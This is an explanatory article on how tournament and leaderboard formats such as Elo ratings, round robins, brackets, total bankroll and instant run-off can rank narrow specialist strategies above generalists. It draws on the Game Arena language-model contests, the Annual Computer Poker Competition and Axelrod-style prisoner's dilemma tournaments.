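# How competition and leaderboard formats reward brittle, narrow strategies in AI systems

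## How a competition turns results into a ranking

Competitions are one of the standard ways to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Programs play chess, poker or video games against each other, or answer a shared set of test questions, and a rule turns the results into a ranking. Researchers have tested AI systems on games since the early days of the field, and some of its best-known results are victories over human champions, such as those of the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now have leaderboards too.

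A system's place in such a ranking depends on how well it plays and on choices the organisers make before the first game: which systems take part, which ones play each other, and how wins and losses add up. Those choices can favour a system that does one thing extremely well but fails as soon as the opponents or conditions change. Part of the reason is arithmetic and can be worked out without looking at a real contest.

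### The parts of a format

The *format* of a competition is everything its organisers fix. Kaggle Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle, is a useful example because its organisers have published the details. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's first three games, in which language models play each other at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf.

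The *field* is the set of entrants, and so also each entrant's pool of opponents. In an open contest the field is whoever enters, but Game Arena's organisers chose theirs. Ten models played in its poker contest.

The schedule determines who plays whom. In a *round robin*, every entrant plays every other the same number of times; Game Arena's poker round robin had 45 pairings of 20,000 hands each. In a *bracket*, or knockout, entrants drop out after losing one or two matches. A match may be a single game or a series, such as a best-of-seven, which ends when one side has won four games. Organisers often seed a bracket by placing the strongest entrants far apart so that they cannot meet early. In the *Swiss system*, common in chess, nobody drops out, and each round pairs entrants with similar scores. On a *ladder*, entrants can join at any time, and a server keeps updating the order.

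Organisers also set the playing conditions. *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (Stephenson, Piette and colleagues, 2019) lists some of the options for contests between game-playing programs: whether entrants know the games in advance, whether they receive the rules or must infer them, and how long they may practise. Some organisers keep back a *held-out test*, meaning opponents, maps or data that entrants cannot see before the final scoring. Even small conditions can change what a contest measures. Game Arena gives a chess model the position and the moves so far but no list of legal moves, and a model that fails four times to produce a legal move loses the game. The contest therefore partly measures the ability to keep track of a board.

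Finally, an *aggregation rule* combines many results into one score or rank. *Tournament design* (Devriesere, Csató and Goossens, 2024), a review of research on sports tournaments, notes that the usual method is to add up points, so that a win over a weak opponent counts as much as a win over a strong one. Other rules count matches won or total winnings. The choice of rule can greatly affect the ranking. In Game Arena's poker contest, GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview but finished last of the ten, far below Gemini. The ranking was based on money, and GPT-5 mini lost about 95 big blinds per 100 hands over the whole contest (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets and the usual unit for winnings).

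### Narrow and brittle strategies

A *narrow strategy* succeeds only against certain opponents, maps or test items. A system is *brittle* if it loses most of its performance after a small change in opponents or conditions. The two often go together, but not always. Game Arena's organisers noticed that all their chess models favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, which is a narrow repertoire. To test whether the models depended on it, they ran a second contest in which each game started from one of twenty popular openings, and the ranking was much the same.

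Average performance in a round robin is a good measure of which entrant would do best against opponents drawn at random from the field. For that purpose, a narrow strategy is not a fault. Someone who wants a poker program to play against beginners should choose the one that wins the most money from them. The ranking becomes misleading when people treat it as a measure of general ability and expect the winner to do well against opponents who were not in the field or under conditions that the contest did not include. A narrow strategy can finish first and still fail completely in those situations.

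### One number per entrant

Summed points ignore the strength of the opposition. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-born physics professor, devised the best-known remedy for chess. An *Elo rating* is a single number per entrant, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If A has rating Ra and B has rating Rb, then

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After each game the player's rating moves by K × (actual score − expected score), where the constant K limits the size of the step, so a win over a much weaker opponent earns almost nothing. Organisers who already have all the results can instead compute every rating at once, by finding the numbers that best match the whole table. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry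 model, and Game Arena uses it for chess.

Elo's adjustment for opponent strength helps when entrants have faced different opponents, but much less in a complete round robin. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proved that the best-fitting ratings are those for which each entrant's predicted win total equals its actual win total. Against the same field, a higher rating means a higher predicted total, so Elo ranks the entrants in a complete round robin in the same order as their average win rates.

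A single rating per entrant also cannot represent a *cycle*, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ratings that match the first two results must place A above B and B above C, so the formula makes A the favourite against C, even though C beats A. For rock, paper and scissors, the best fit gives all three the same rating and an expected score of 50% in every pairing, although each result is certain.

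Cycles also occur among real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at two variants of AlphaGo and a third Go program, Zen. The first variant beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

Elo ratings can misrepresent results even without a cycle, because odds multiply under the Elo formula. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the formula implies that A beats C at 6 to 1. Balduzzi and colleagues showed that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of results exactly only if this holds for every three entrants. This condition is strict, and an entrant breaks it by beating weak opponents more often than its other results would suggest.

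### A generalist and a specialist

Suppose a generalist wins 55% of its games against a specialist. The generalist wins 80% of its games against weak entrants, and the specialist wins 98%. There is no cycle, since the generalist wins most of its games against every opponent. With one weak entrant in the field, the generalist's round-robin average is (55 + 80)/2 = 67.5% and the specialist's is (45 + 98)/2 = 71.5%, so the specialist ranks first.

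More weak entrants widen the gap:

| Weak entrants | Generalist's average | Specialist's average | Specialist's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 45.0% | −10.0 |
| 1 | 67.5% | 71.5% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 80.3% | 8.7 |
| 3 | 73.8% | 84.8% | 11.0 |
| 5 | 75.8% | 89.2% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 77.7% | 93.2% | 15.5 |

With n weak entrants, the specialist leads the generalist by (18n − 10)/(n + 1) percentage points. The 10 is what the specialist loses in the direct pairing, and the 18 is what it gains on the generalist from each weak opponent. Because the average divides by the number of opponents, each newcomer adds less than the one before, and the lead approaches 18 points without reaching it. Neither player changes between the top row and the bottom one. Ten copies of one bad program would have the same effect as ten different weak entrants, which is why some rating methods try to discount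 duplicates.

Elo also ranks the specialist above the generalist. The ratings that best fit the three-player table put the specialist about 23 points ahead, which predicts that it wins 53% of its games against the generalist, when it actually wins 45%. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) describe the same problem more generally in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. In their example, player 1 narrowly beats both rivals, player 2 beats player 3 by a large margin, and Elo ranks player 2 first over a wide range of win rates. If player 1 wins 55% of its games against each rival, Elo ranks player 2 first once it beats player 3 a little more than 65% of the time.

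In voting theory, an entrant that beats every rival head to head is called the *Condorcet winner*. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024) show in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* that Elo can fail to rank the Condorcet winner first, and they propose a rating method that always ranks it first. In this example, simpler rules would also put the generalist first. It wins every pairing, so it would come first if the organisers counted pairings won. It would also come first under an instant run-off, which repeatedly removes the entrant with the lowest total and recomputes the totals.

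In Game Arena's poker ranking, Grok 4 comes close to being a specialist. It finished third with winnings of 27.1 big blinds per 100 hands, well ahead of fourth-placed Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.6, yet it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. One of those three was against GPT-5 mini, the weakest model in the field, which it beat in 90% of their matches. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute Grok 4's position to large margins in favourable pairings. First place did not depend on this effect, since GPT-5.2 won the most money and also beat all nine of its rivals.

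### What a bracket changes

In a best-of-seven final between the generalist and the specialist, the weak entrants no longer count. The generalist's chance of taking the series is

0.55⁴ × (1 + 4 × 0.45 + 10 × 0.45² + 20 × 0.45³) ≈ 0.61

where the four terms in the bracket cover a fourth win after zero, one, two or three defeats. So the better head-to-head player wins about 61% of the time, which is an improvement on certain second place but hardly a guarantee.

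The generalist must also reach the final. In a four-player bracket with two weak entrants and one game per match, if the organisers keep the two strong players apart, the specialist wins the title 54% of the time and the generalist 44%, because the generalist loses one opening game in five. If the two meet in the first round, each has a 44% chance. If every match is best of seven, the generalist's chance rises to 59% under either draw. Much of a bracket's apparent protection against specialists comes from the length of its matches, and short matches can remove it.

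Luck also distorts results most when few games are played. Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues (2012), in *Randomness in Competitions*, study a model in which the weaker side wins any game with the same fixed probability. If that probability is 40%, the weakest of sixteen teams has a 2.6% chance of winning a single-elimination bracket, which takes 15 games and requires it to win four in a row. A league in which every pair meets twice takes 240 games, and the weakest team's chance of winning it shrinks exponentially as the number of teams grows. The best team can still fail to win a league, and making its win nearly certain requires the total number of games to grow with the cube of the number of teams. As a compromise, Ben-Naim and colleagues suggest a short preliminary round followed by a long league among the qualifiers.

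Research on sport mostly favours the round robin as well. In *The efficacy of tournament designs*, Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021) define efficacy as a format's ability to reproduce the ranking of the players by strength. Several simulation studies reviewed by Devriesere and colleagues find that round robins do this better than knockouts. In one, on Czech ice hockey, adding a play-off stage after the league cut the strongest team's chance of winning the title from 48% to 39%.

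However, these results show how luck affects a ranking, and they provide little evidence about specialists. Ben-Naim and colleagues assume that the underdog has the same chance of winning in every game, and many of the sports simulations calculate each win probability from one strength number per player. Neither assumption allows for a player who beats weak opponents easily but loses narrowly to the best. A round robin can be the most reliable way to recover a true order of strength where one exists and still rank such a specialist first, and each extra game makes that ranking more likely.

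A round robin reduces luck but heavily rewards beating weak entrants. A bracket gives weak entrants less weight, but its result depends on the draw and a few games. Game Arena uses both, for different purposes. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the August 2025 post that launched the platform, eight models would play a single-elimination chess exhibition for the audience, while the official ranking would come from over a hundred matches between every pair of models.

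Some schedules fall between the two. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of Game Arena, with 39 models and ten games, in which a scheduler stops arranging games between two models once there is enough evidence of which is stronger. This cut the number of games by about 62%. The aim was to save money, but such a schedule also reduces the share of games between mismatched models, which can change a ranking. If the generalist and the specialist each play the weak entrant only a sixth as often as they play each other, the same Elo fit that put the specialist 23 points ahead puts the generalist about 24 points ahead.

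The choice of aggregation rule affected the ranking of these models somewhat. When Plomecka and colleagues recomputed it under six other rules, at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five, and the level of agreement implies that roughly 20 to 30 of the 741 pairs of models changed order. That is reassuring for a pool of broadly similar, general-purpose models averaged over ten games, but it is weaker evidence about a contest in a single game with a few strong programs and many weak ones. They also acknowledge that their rating assumes one underlying strength per model and depends on which models and games are in the pool.

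## Computer poker: one table of results, two winners

The Annual Computer Poker Competition had a few strong programs and usually some very weak ones. It ran from 2006 to 2017, according to *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023). Its organisers usually gave prizes under two rules. Several full tables of results have survived, so it is possible to work out exactly why the two rules produced different winners.

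The game was Texas Hold'em, played in most events by two players. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear in three stages, with betting before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. The rules fix the size of every bet in *limit* poker, while *no-limit* poker lets players bet any amount up to all their chips. The competition reset both players' chips after each hand and scored programs by their average winnings per hand.

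### Playing every hand twice

A program with two aces will usually win money even if it plays badly. To reduce this kind of luck, the organisers used duplicate matches. *Computer poker* (Rubin and Watson, 2011) describes the procedure: two programs play a set of hands, the organisers wipe their memories, and the programs play the same hands again with the cards swapped.

Suppose program A has the aces, program B has a seven and a two, and A wins six small bets. (A small bet is the fixed bet in the early rounds of limit poker, and the competition's usual unit.) In the replay, B has the aces and wins only four. The value of the aces cancels out, and A is two small bets ahead because it played the two sides of the deal better.

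In the 2006 bankroll tournament, each match had 1,000 hands, and each pair of programs played twenty matches in each direction, for a total of 40,000 hands. Even so, some luck remains. Lisý and Bowling (2016) combined duplicate matches with a second statistical technique in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, but the margins of error shrank by only about 20%. Wiping the memories also puts programs that study their opponents at a disadvantage, because they have to start again in every match.

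### Two ways to add up the winnings

The *total bankroll* rule ranks the programs in a round robin by money won. The organisers calculate each program's average winnings per hand against each opponent, then average those figures to get its overall score.

An *instant run-off* starts from the same table and repeatedly removes the program with the lowest average until one remains. Each removal also deletes the money other programs had won from the eliminated program.

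A program that beats every rival always wins a run-off, but it may not win on total bankroll. In two-player poker one side wins what the other loses, so the averages in each round of a run-off add up to zero. The unbeaten program's average is above zero, so some other program's must be below zero, and the unbeaten program can never be last.

In the early years the organisers sometimes used a simpler measure than total bankroll. They counted how many opponents each program had beaten, regardless of the size of each win.

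### No-limit poker in 2008

Four programs entered the two-player no-limit event in 2008, and each pair played 100,000 hands. The *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* gives the results in small bets per hand:

| Program | v. Hyperborean08 | v. BluffBot 3.0 | v. Tartanian2 | v. Ballarat | Average | Average without Ballarat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2 | −0.625 | −0.611 | – | 5.371 | 1.378 | −0.618 |
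| BluffBot 3.0 | −0.109 | – | 0.611 | 2.566 | 1.023 | 0.251 |
| Hyperborean08 | – | 0.109 | 0.625 | 2.130 | 0.954 | 0.367 |
| Ballarat | −2.130 | −2.566 | −5.371 | – | −3.355 | – |

Tartanian2, from Carnegie Mellon University, had the best average, (−0.625 − 0.611 + 5.371)/3 = 1.378. It lost to two of its three opponents, and all of its winnings came from the third, Ballarat. Ballarat was so weak that it would have lost less to every opponent by folding every hand, which loses only the forced bets, an average of three quarters of a big blind per hand.

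The official rule was instant run-off. Ballarat dropped out first. Tartanian2's average then fell to −0.618, so it dropped out next. That left Hyperborean08, from the University of Alberta, against BluffBot, by the hobbyist Teppo Salonen. Hyperborean08 had beaten BluffBot by 0.109 per hand, with a margin of error of 0.046, and took first place.

Hyperborean08 beat every other program, BluffBot beat all but Hyperborean08, and Tartanian2 beat only Ballarat, so the table contains no cycle. Ranking by total bankroll would have reversed the order of these three, because those that did worse against the other two did better against Ballarat, where the sums were much larger.

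### Counting wins

Nine programs played in the limit event that year, with 60,000 hands between each pair. The event had two official rankings, one by total bankroll and one by wins, with a run-off to break ties. GS4-Beta, also from Carnegie Mellon, came first on bankroll with an average of 0.201 but won only four of its eight pairings. Hyperborean08-Equilibrium won all eight of its pairings but came third on bankroll, with 0.181.

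GS4-Beta lost to each of the next four programs in the bankroll ranking, by 0.02 to 0.036 per hand. It made up for these losses against the two weakest entrants, GUS and Dr. Sahbak, from which it won 0.695 and 0.713. Hyperborean08-Equilibrium won 0.476 and 0.566 from the same two. Without those two opponents, GS4-Beta's average falls to 0.033 and Hyperborean08-Equilibrium's to 0.067. An instant run-off on this table would also have put Hyperborean08-Equilibrium first, with GS4-Beta fifth.

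Two of the eight wins in the perfect record were narrow, however. The win over its sister program, Hyperborean08-Online, was by 0.002 per hand with a margin of error of 0.014, so the two were effectively level. The win over GGValuta was by 0.005 with a margin of 0.004. A rule that counts wins gives these results the same weight as a win by half a small bet per hand. Three programs tied for second place with six wins each. They had beaten one another in a cycle, but all three of those results were within the margin of error, so the cycle may have been chance.

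Total bankroll has the same problem when averages are close. GS4-Beta's lead over Hyperborean08-Online was 0.007, about the size of the margin of error on each program's average. There is much stronger evidence that GS4-Beta lost to the unbeaten program but still finished well ahead of it on bankroll.

The first competition, in 2006, produced a cycle among three programs. Littman and Zinkevich report in *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* that BluffBot beat Monash BPP by 0.527 small bets per hand, Monash BPP beat Teddy by 1.168, and Teddy beat BluffBot by 0.190. Each margin was more than six times its standard deviation, so the cycle was clearly real. It did not affect first place, since Hyperborean beat all three, but the order below first place depended on which programs were included. Among the three alone, Monash BPP has the best average because it beat Teddy by so much. With Hyperborean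 included, BluffBot moves ahead, because Monash BPP lost heavily to Hyperborean and BluffBot lost narrowly. Counting wins would have tied all three, with one each.

### The corrected result of 2016

More hands can settle a close result, but only if they are new. In 2016 Baby Tartanian8, a later Carnegie Mellon program, won the no-limit event on total bankroll, but published accounts disagree about its place in the run-off. *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest* (Spice, 2016) and *Baby Tartanian8*, by the program's creators, Brown and Sandholm (2016), both put it third.

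Those accounts repeat a result that the organisers later withdrew. In August, Waugh (2016) announced in *ACPC 2016* that the extra matches meant to separate the top four programs had all used the same sequence of cards, because of a mistake in the random seeds. Swapping the cards made each deal fair, but the matches kept testing the programs on the same few situations. Waugh put the effective sample size at two. The organisers ran new matches, and the corrected order was Baby Tartanian8, Slumbot and Act1. Baby Tartanian8 therefore won under both rules, as Spice and Froelich later reported in *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition*.

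The corrected margins were still small. According to Lisý and Bowling, Slumbot lost to the winner by about 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of about 10.

### Separate programs for separate prizes

Teams soon noticed that the two rules favored different programs. *Meet Hyperborean, the Poker-Playing AI* (Gibson, 2012) explains how the Alberta team approached each rule. For the run-off, the team tried to approximate an *equilibrium strategy*. In a two-player zero-sum game, such a strategy guarantees an expected result that no opponent can reduce. In poker, if the players alternate seats, this means at least breaking even on average. A run-off removes the biggest loser in each round, so a program that never loses on average is safe.

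An equilibrium strategy does not adjust to an opponent's mistakes. If an opponent folds too often, bluffing more would win more money. But a program that bluffs too much will lose to an opponent that calls, so an equilibrium strategy bluffs at the same rate against both. To compete on total bankroll, the Alberta team modified its method to win more from weak players.

The full game was too large to solve, so teams computed equilibria of simplified versions. The resulting programs were hard for the other entrants to beat, but Lisý and Bowling showed that they could still lose heavily to an opponent designed to beat them.

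By 2010, several entries had a rule in their names, either TBR (total bankroll) or IRO (instant run-off). The results listed by Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group (2010) include TBR and IRO versions of both Hyperborean and Tartanian4. In two-player no-limit poker, Tartanian4-TBR won on bankroll and Hyperborean-IRO won the run-off, where Tartanian4-IRO came third.

Bard (2016), in *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems*, measured what this specialisation cost. Bard, a member of the Alberta team, compared its two entries in the 2013 limit competition against the same eight opponents. The run-off entry was more defensive. The bankroll entry chose during play among four strategies, each built to exploit a particular program from an earlier competition. The results are in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

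| Opponent | Bankroll entry | Run-off entry |
|---|---|---|
| marv | −37 | 15 |
| zbot | −26 | 10 |
| neo poker lab | −32 | −11 |
| littlerock | −11 | 22 |
| propokertools | −8 | 27 |
| HITSZ CS 13 | 159 | 157 |
| liacc | 527 | 390 |
| slugathorus | 617 | 441 |
| Average | 149 | 131 |

The bankroll entry did worse than the run-off entry against all five strong opponents and lost money to each. It had the higher average because it won 137 more per hand from liacc and 176 more from slugathorus. Without those two opponents, the run-off entry leads by about 37 to 8. The team had deliberately built a specialist and a generalist, and each was the better choice under its own rule.

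Under total bankroll scoring, a program could beat every opponent and still finish second. IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament* reports that this happened to Hyperborean in the 2012 no-limit event, where it won the run-off but came second on bankroll to Little.Rock, which had taken more chips from weak entrants.

The gap was still large in the last competition. Waugh (2017), in *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, lists thirteen no-limit entrants. PokerBot5 was second on total bankroll with 327 thousandths of a big blind per hand, almost level with Intermission's 330. In the run-off it came fifth, with an average loss of 209 against the four programs above it. To reach its bankroll score it must have averaged roughly 600 against the other eight. (The figure is approximate because two teams entered different programs for the two rules.)

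Waugh was only about 65% confident in the order of the top two programs by bankroll, and said settling it would take too many resources. A run-off requires fewer extra matches because only the programs still in contention play them, whereas a bankroll average depends on results against the whole field.

### Whether beating weak players is a skill

Total bankroll had some merit as a rule, because taking money from players who make mistakes is a large part of poker. A program that breaks even against experts but wins little from beginners is missing an important skill. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (Sonawane and Chheda, 2024) points out that real opponents, especially humans, do not play equilibrium strategies, and that a program can earn more by exploiting their errors. The organisers of Game Arena's poker contest between language models took a similar view of the game.

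The competition's organisers recognised this early on. AAAI, the scientific society whose conference hosted the 2007 event, said in its announcement that the judging would cover robustness (the ability to beat any opponent head to head) and learning (the ability to win more money from weaker opponents). On this view, the two prizes measured different abilities, and there was no reason to expect the same winner.

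There is also good evidence that exploitation can work against new opponents. *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* (Bard, Johanson and Burch, 2013) describes a program that estimates during a match how well each of several prepared strategies would do, and shifts towards the better ones. The team prepared the strategies using records of programs from 2010, then tested the program against the 2011 limit field. Bard's later account gives its average as 317 thousandths of a big blind per hand, against 277 for the program in second place. The team's original 2011 entry had averaged 224 and come third. None of the prepared strategies targeted a 2011 program, so the improvement did not come only from memorising the field.

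But a high bankroll score does not show that a program has this ability. A fixed strategy may happen to suit one very weak opponent. Even a program that doesn't try to exploit anyone can win a great deal from a bad enough player. In 2013, zbot, which approximated an equilibrium, won 449 thousandths of a big blind per hand from slugathorus. Littman and Zinkevich note that the 2006 programs did very little learning, so most of the differences in how much they won from weak rivals must have come from strategies fixed in advance.

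Exploitation also depends on having exploitable opponents. In the 2012 limit event, most of the field played close to equilibrium, and Slumbot won on total bankroll with an average of only 29. Alberta's adaptive program came fourth with 7, and Gibson thought an ordinary approximate equilibrium would often have done better. Bard calls very weak or faulty programs "kingmakers" because whoever won the most from them effectively won the event, as had happened in several bankroll contests.

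After 2012 the organisers made two changes to total bankroll. They added deliberately weak programs to the two-player limit event to reward exploitation, and they capped the winnings that counted from any one opponent at 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is what a program loses by always folding. The cap made it harder to win by beating a single weak program. In the 2013 limit event, marv came first with 200 and feste second with 179. Without the cap, feste would have won by 210 to 200. In the 2008 no-limit event, any cap below about 2.3 small bets per hand would have put Hyperborean08 first on bankroll as well as in the run-off.

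The cap also limited the reward for exploiting opponents, the skill the bankroll prize was supposed to encourage. In 2013, one program won 1,564 from slugathorus but got credit for only 750, which was 301 more than zbot won without trying to exploit anyone. Bard considered the right balance an unsolved problem. A cap seems a reasonable compromise to me only if the field has several different weak programs, since a program must then exploit more than one kind of mistake to score well.

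## Prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors contests

The prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors have much simpler rules than poker, and many of the programs that play them are only a few lines long. Researchers can rerun a whole contest after removing, adding or duplicating entrants, and see how much the result depended on the mix of entrants.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Usually, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more points in a single game whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators. In the *iterated* version, the same pair plays many times, so each player can respond to what the other did earlier. The game is not zero-sum, since over 200 moves two players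 who always cooperate score 600 each, while two who always defect score 200 each.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two round-robin tournaments for programs that played the prisoner's dilemma. In the first, each of the 14 entrants played 200 moves against every other entrant, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and total points decided the ranking. The winner was Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's last move. For the second tournament, Axelrod sent entrants an analysis of the first and stopped telling them how long matches would last. Tit for Tat won again in a field of 63.

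Tit for Tat cannot outscore its opponent in any match. It defects only after the opponent has defected, so it either ties or loses by at most five points. It won on total points because most opponents ended up cooperating with it. Many researchers took the two victories as evidence that it was a good strategy in general.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, questioned that conclusion. (Amnon Rapoport is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted Tit for Tat.) They reprinted the full score table from the first tournament. Eight programs were "nice", meaning they never defected first, except in some cases at the very end. They scored about 600 against one another and took the first eight places. Their order depended mostly on two other entrants, submitted by Graaskamp and Downing, which Axelrod called "kingmakers".

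Tit for Tat scored 597 against each kingmaker. None of the other seven did well against both. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program, for example, scored 601 against Downing's but only 310 against Graaskamp's. Recalculating the averages from the table shows how much this mattered:

| Program | Full field | Without Graaskamp | Without Downing | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 504.5 | 497.9 | 497.9 | 490.3 |
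| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500.5 | 514.1 | 493.3 | 507.4 |
| Nydegger | 485.9 | 489.6 | 509.3 | 515.2 |
| Grofman | 482.5 | 490.1 | 494.9 | 504.0 |
| Shubik | 480.7 | 490.2 | 495.7 | 507.1 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 477.7 | 489.1 | 497.6 | 511.3 |
| Friedman | 473.5 | 485.4 | 492.5 | 506.8 |
| Davis | 471.8 | 483.6 | 491.6 | 505.8 |

Tit for Tat would have come second if just one of the kingmakers had been absent, and last of the eight if both had. This doesn't make it a specialist, because a generalist should be able to do well against two difficult opponents that defeated the other strategies. But its first place depended on two of the fifteen programs, so the result is weak support for general advice about how to play.

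### Other ways to pick a winner

Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won. Tit for Tat, with no wins, came last. Feld's program came first with twelve wins, although it was eleventh on points. The correlation between the two rankings was close to zero (−0.10), and in a later contest with 223 programs it was clearly negative (−0.45).

That comparison is a weaker criticism than it sounds. A program that always defects can never lose a match, but it scores only one point a move against an opponent that defects back. Counting wins would reward programs for not falling behind rather than for cooperating, and Axelrod had told entrants to maximise points.

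In another test, Rapoport and colleagues split the fifteen programs into three groups of five and sent the group winners to a three-way final. They tried all 756,756 possible draws. Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1% of draws, but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0%, and Stein and Rapoport's won 24.8%.

Most finals were between nice programs, which scored almost the same against each other. In a round robin of the eight nice programs alone, all the totals fall within five points, out of about 4,790. The two most frequent winners seem to have got ahead by defecting in the last two moves. Each beat Tit for Tat by 600 to 595, which is exactly the result of cooperating for 198 moves and then defecting twice. This works only if a program knows when the match will end. So the new format changed the winner mainly by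 giving more weight to a few points at the end of each match.

In a 2014 online contest, eleven programs played matches of 100 moves, and the lower-scoring half dropped out after each round robin. Programs could also simulate their opponents before moving. The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times. A program that always defected never survived the first round. In 963 runs, the same three programs reached the end, cooperated throughout and tied.

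In 32 runs, a program called TatForTit won by defecting shortly before the end of a match. In one pairing, such a defection lowered the opponent's score by five points and TatForTit's own by two. Losing two points is a disadvantage when programs are ranked by total points, but it can be worthwhile when the goal is to outlast a rival. Elimination removed the crude defectors early, but it also rewarded the survivors for defecting against each other.

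### Adding new opponents

The original Fortran programs for the second tournament still exist. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the repeats. Otto Borufsen's program, which had originally come third, won 31%, so it might have won the original tournament with slightly different luck. Borufsen's program plays much like Tit for Tat, but every 25 moves it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it starts defecting if the opponent looks random or hostile.

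Knight and colleagues then added strategies from a modern collection of 209, testing every combination of one, two, three or four newcomers. Tit for Tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. These figures are not directly comparable with the 63%, because they use scores averaged over 250 repetitions, which removes much of the luck. Tit for Tat therefore usually won when nearly all its opponents came from the original field.

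But that field suited Tit for Tat unusually well. Entrants knew that it had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated with programs like it. On average, programs in the reproduced tournament cooperated on 75% of moves. When Knight and colleagues combined the original field with the whole modern collection, the best original program, Borufsen's, came sixteenth out of 272 strategies. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament of 176 strategies in which Tit for Tat never finished first in 50,000 repetitions.

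A small change in conditions had a similar effect. When each move had a 1% chance of flipping to its opposite, Tit for Tat lost first place in the original field and finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. After one accidental defection, two copies of Tit for Tat keep punishing each other. Knight and colleagues point out that this test is a little unfair, since entrants would probably have written more forgiving programs if they had expected mistakes.

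Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, varied the set of competing strategies much more widely. In each of 11,400 trials, they drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random from a collection of 195 and ran four tournaments with them, for 45,600 tournaments in total. One tournament had matches of a fixed length, one had random mistakes, one had matches that could end after any move, and one had both mistakes and random endings.

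Two closely related strategies show what specialisation cost. Both are small rule tables tuned by an evolutionary search, one without mistakes and the other with them. Ranked by typical finishing position, and leaving out tournaments with extreme settings, they placed as follows:

| Tournament type | Trained without mistakes | Trained with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 2nd | 4th |
| Mistakes | 14th | 2nd |
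| Random ending | 1st | 2nd |
| Mistakes and random ending | Below 15th | 4th |

The strategy trained with mistakes ranked a place or two lower than the other strategy in the settings where the other did best, but it did far better in the two noisy settings. No strategy was best in every setting. The winners of most types of tournament cooperated about as often as the average entrant, so the right amount of cooperation depended on who else was playing. These winners were also quicker to exploit weak opponents than Axelrod's advice suggests.

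These random fields were not a true held-out test, because ten of the top fifteen strategies in the fixed-length tournaments had been trained against strategies from the same collection. Glynatsi and colleagues expected those ten to do well. The experiment is better evidence that the ranking changes with the conditions than that the trained strategies would beat unfamiliar opponents.

### Programs that throw matches

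For the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book on the tournaments, organisers held new contests in 2004 and 2005 and allowed people to submit several programs. In October 2004 the University of Southampton (2004) announced that its team had won with programs that recognised one another and colluded, and said that this solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy".

The team later explained its method in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007). The team entered four groups of 28 programs, 112 in all. Each program opened with a prearranged sequence of moves as a password, using an error-correcting code so that the password would still work if a move was occasionally flipped. Once a helper recognised its group's leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected. Two helpers that recognised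 each other both cooperated. Helpers always defected against outsiders.

Over 200 moves, a helper gives its leader nearly 1,000 points, compared with 600 from mutual cooperation. An outsider gets only about 200 from the same helper, even if it defects back. Each helper can therefore put its leader up to 800 points ahead of an outside rival, and a round robin ranked by total score doesn't limit how many helpers a leader can benefit from.

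*On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, gives the 2004 results for the league without mistakes. Southampton programs took the top three places among 223 entries, with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. The next program, a standard strategy that defects forever once an opponent has defected, scored 100,611. The economist John Quiggin, in a comment on Crooked Timber's *Iterated PD* (2004), observed that the victory depended on rewarding only the top places, since the team's average score was apparently low.

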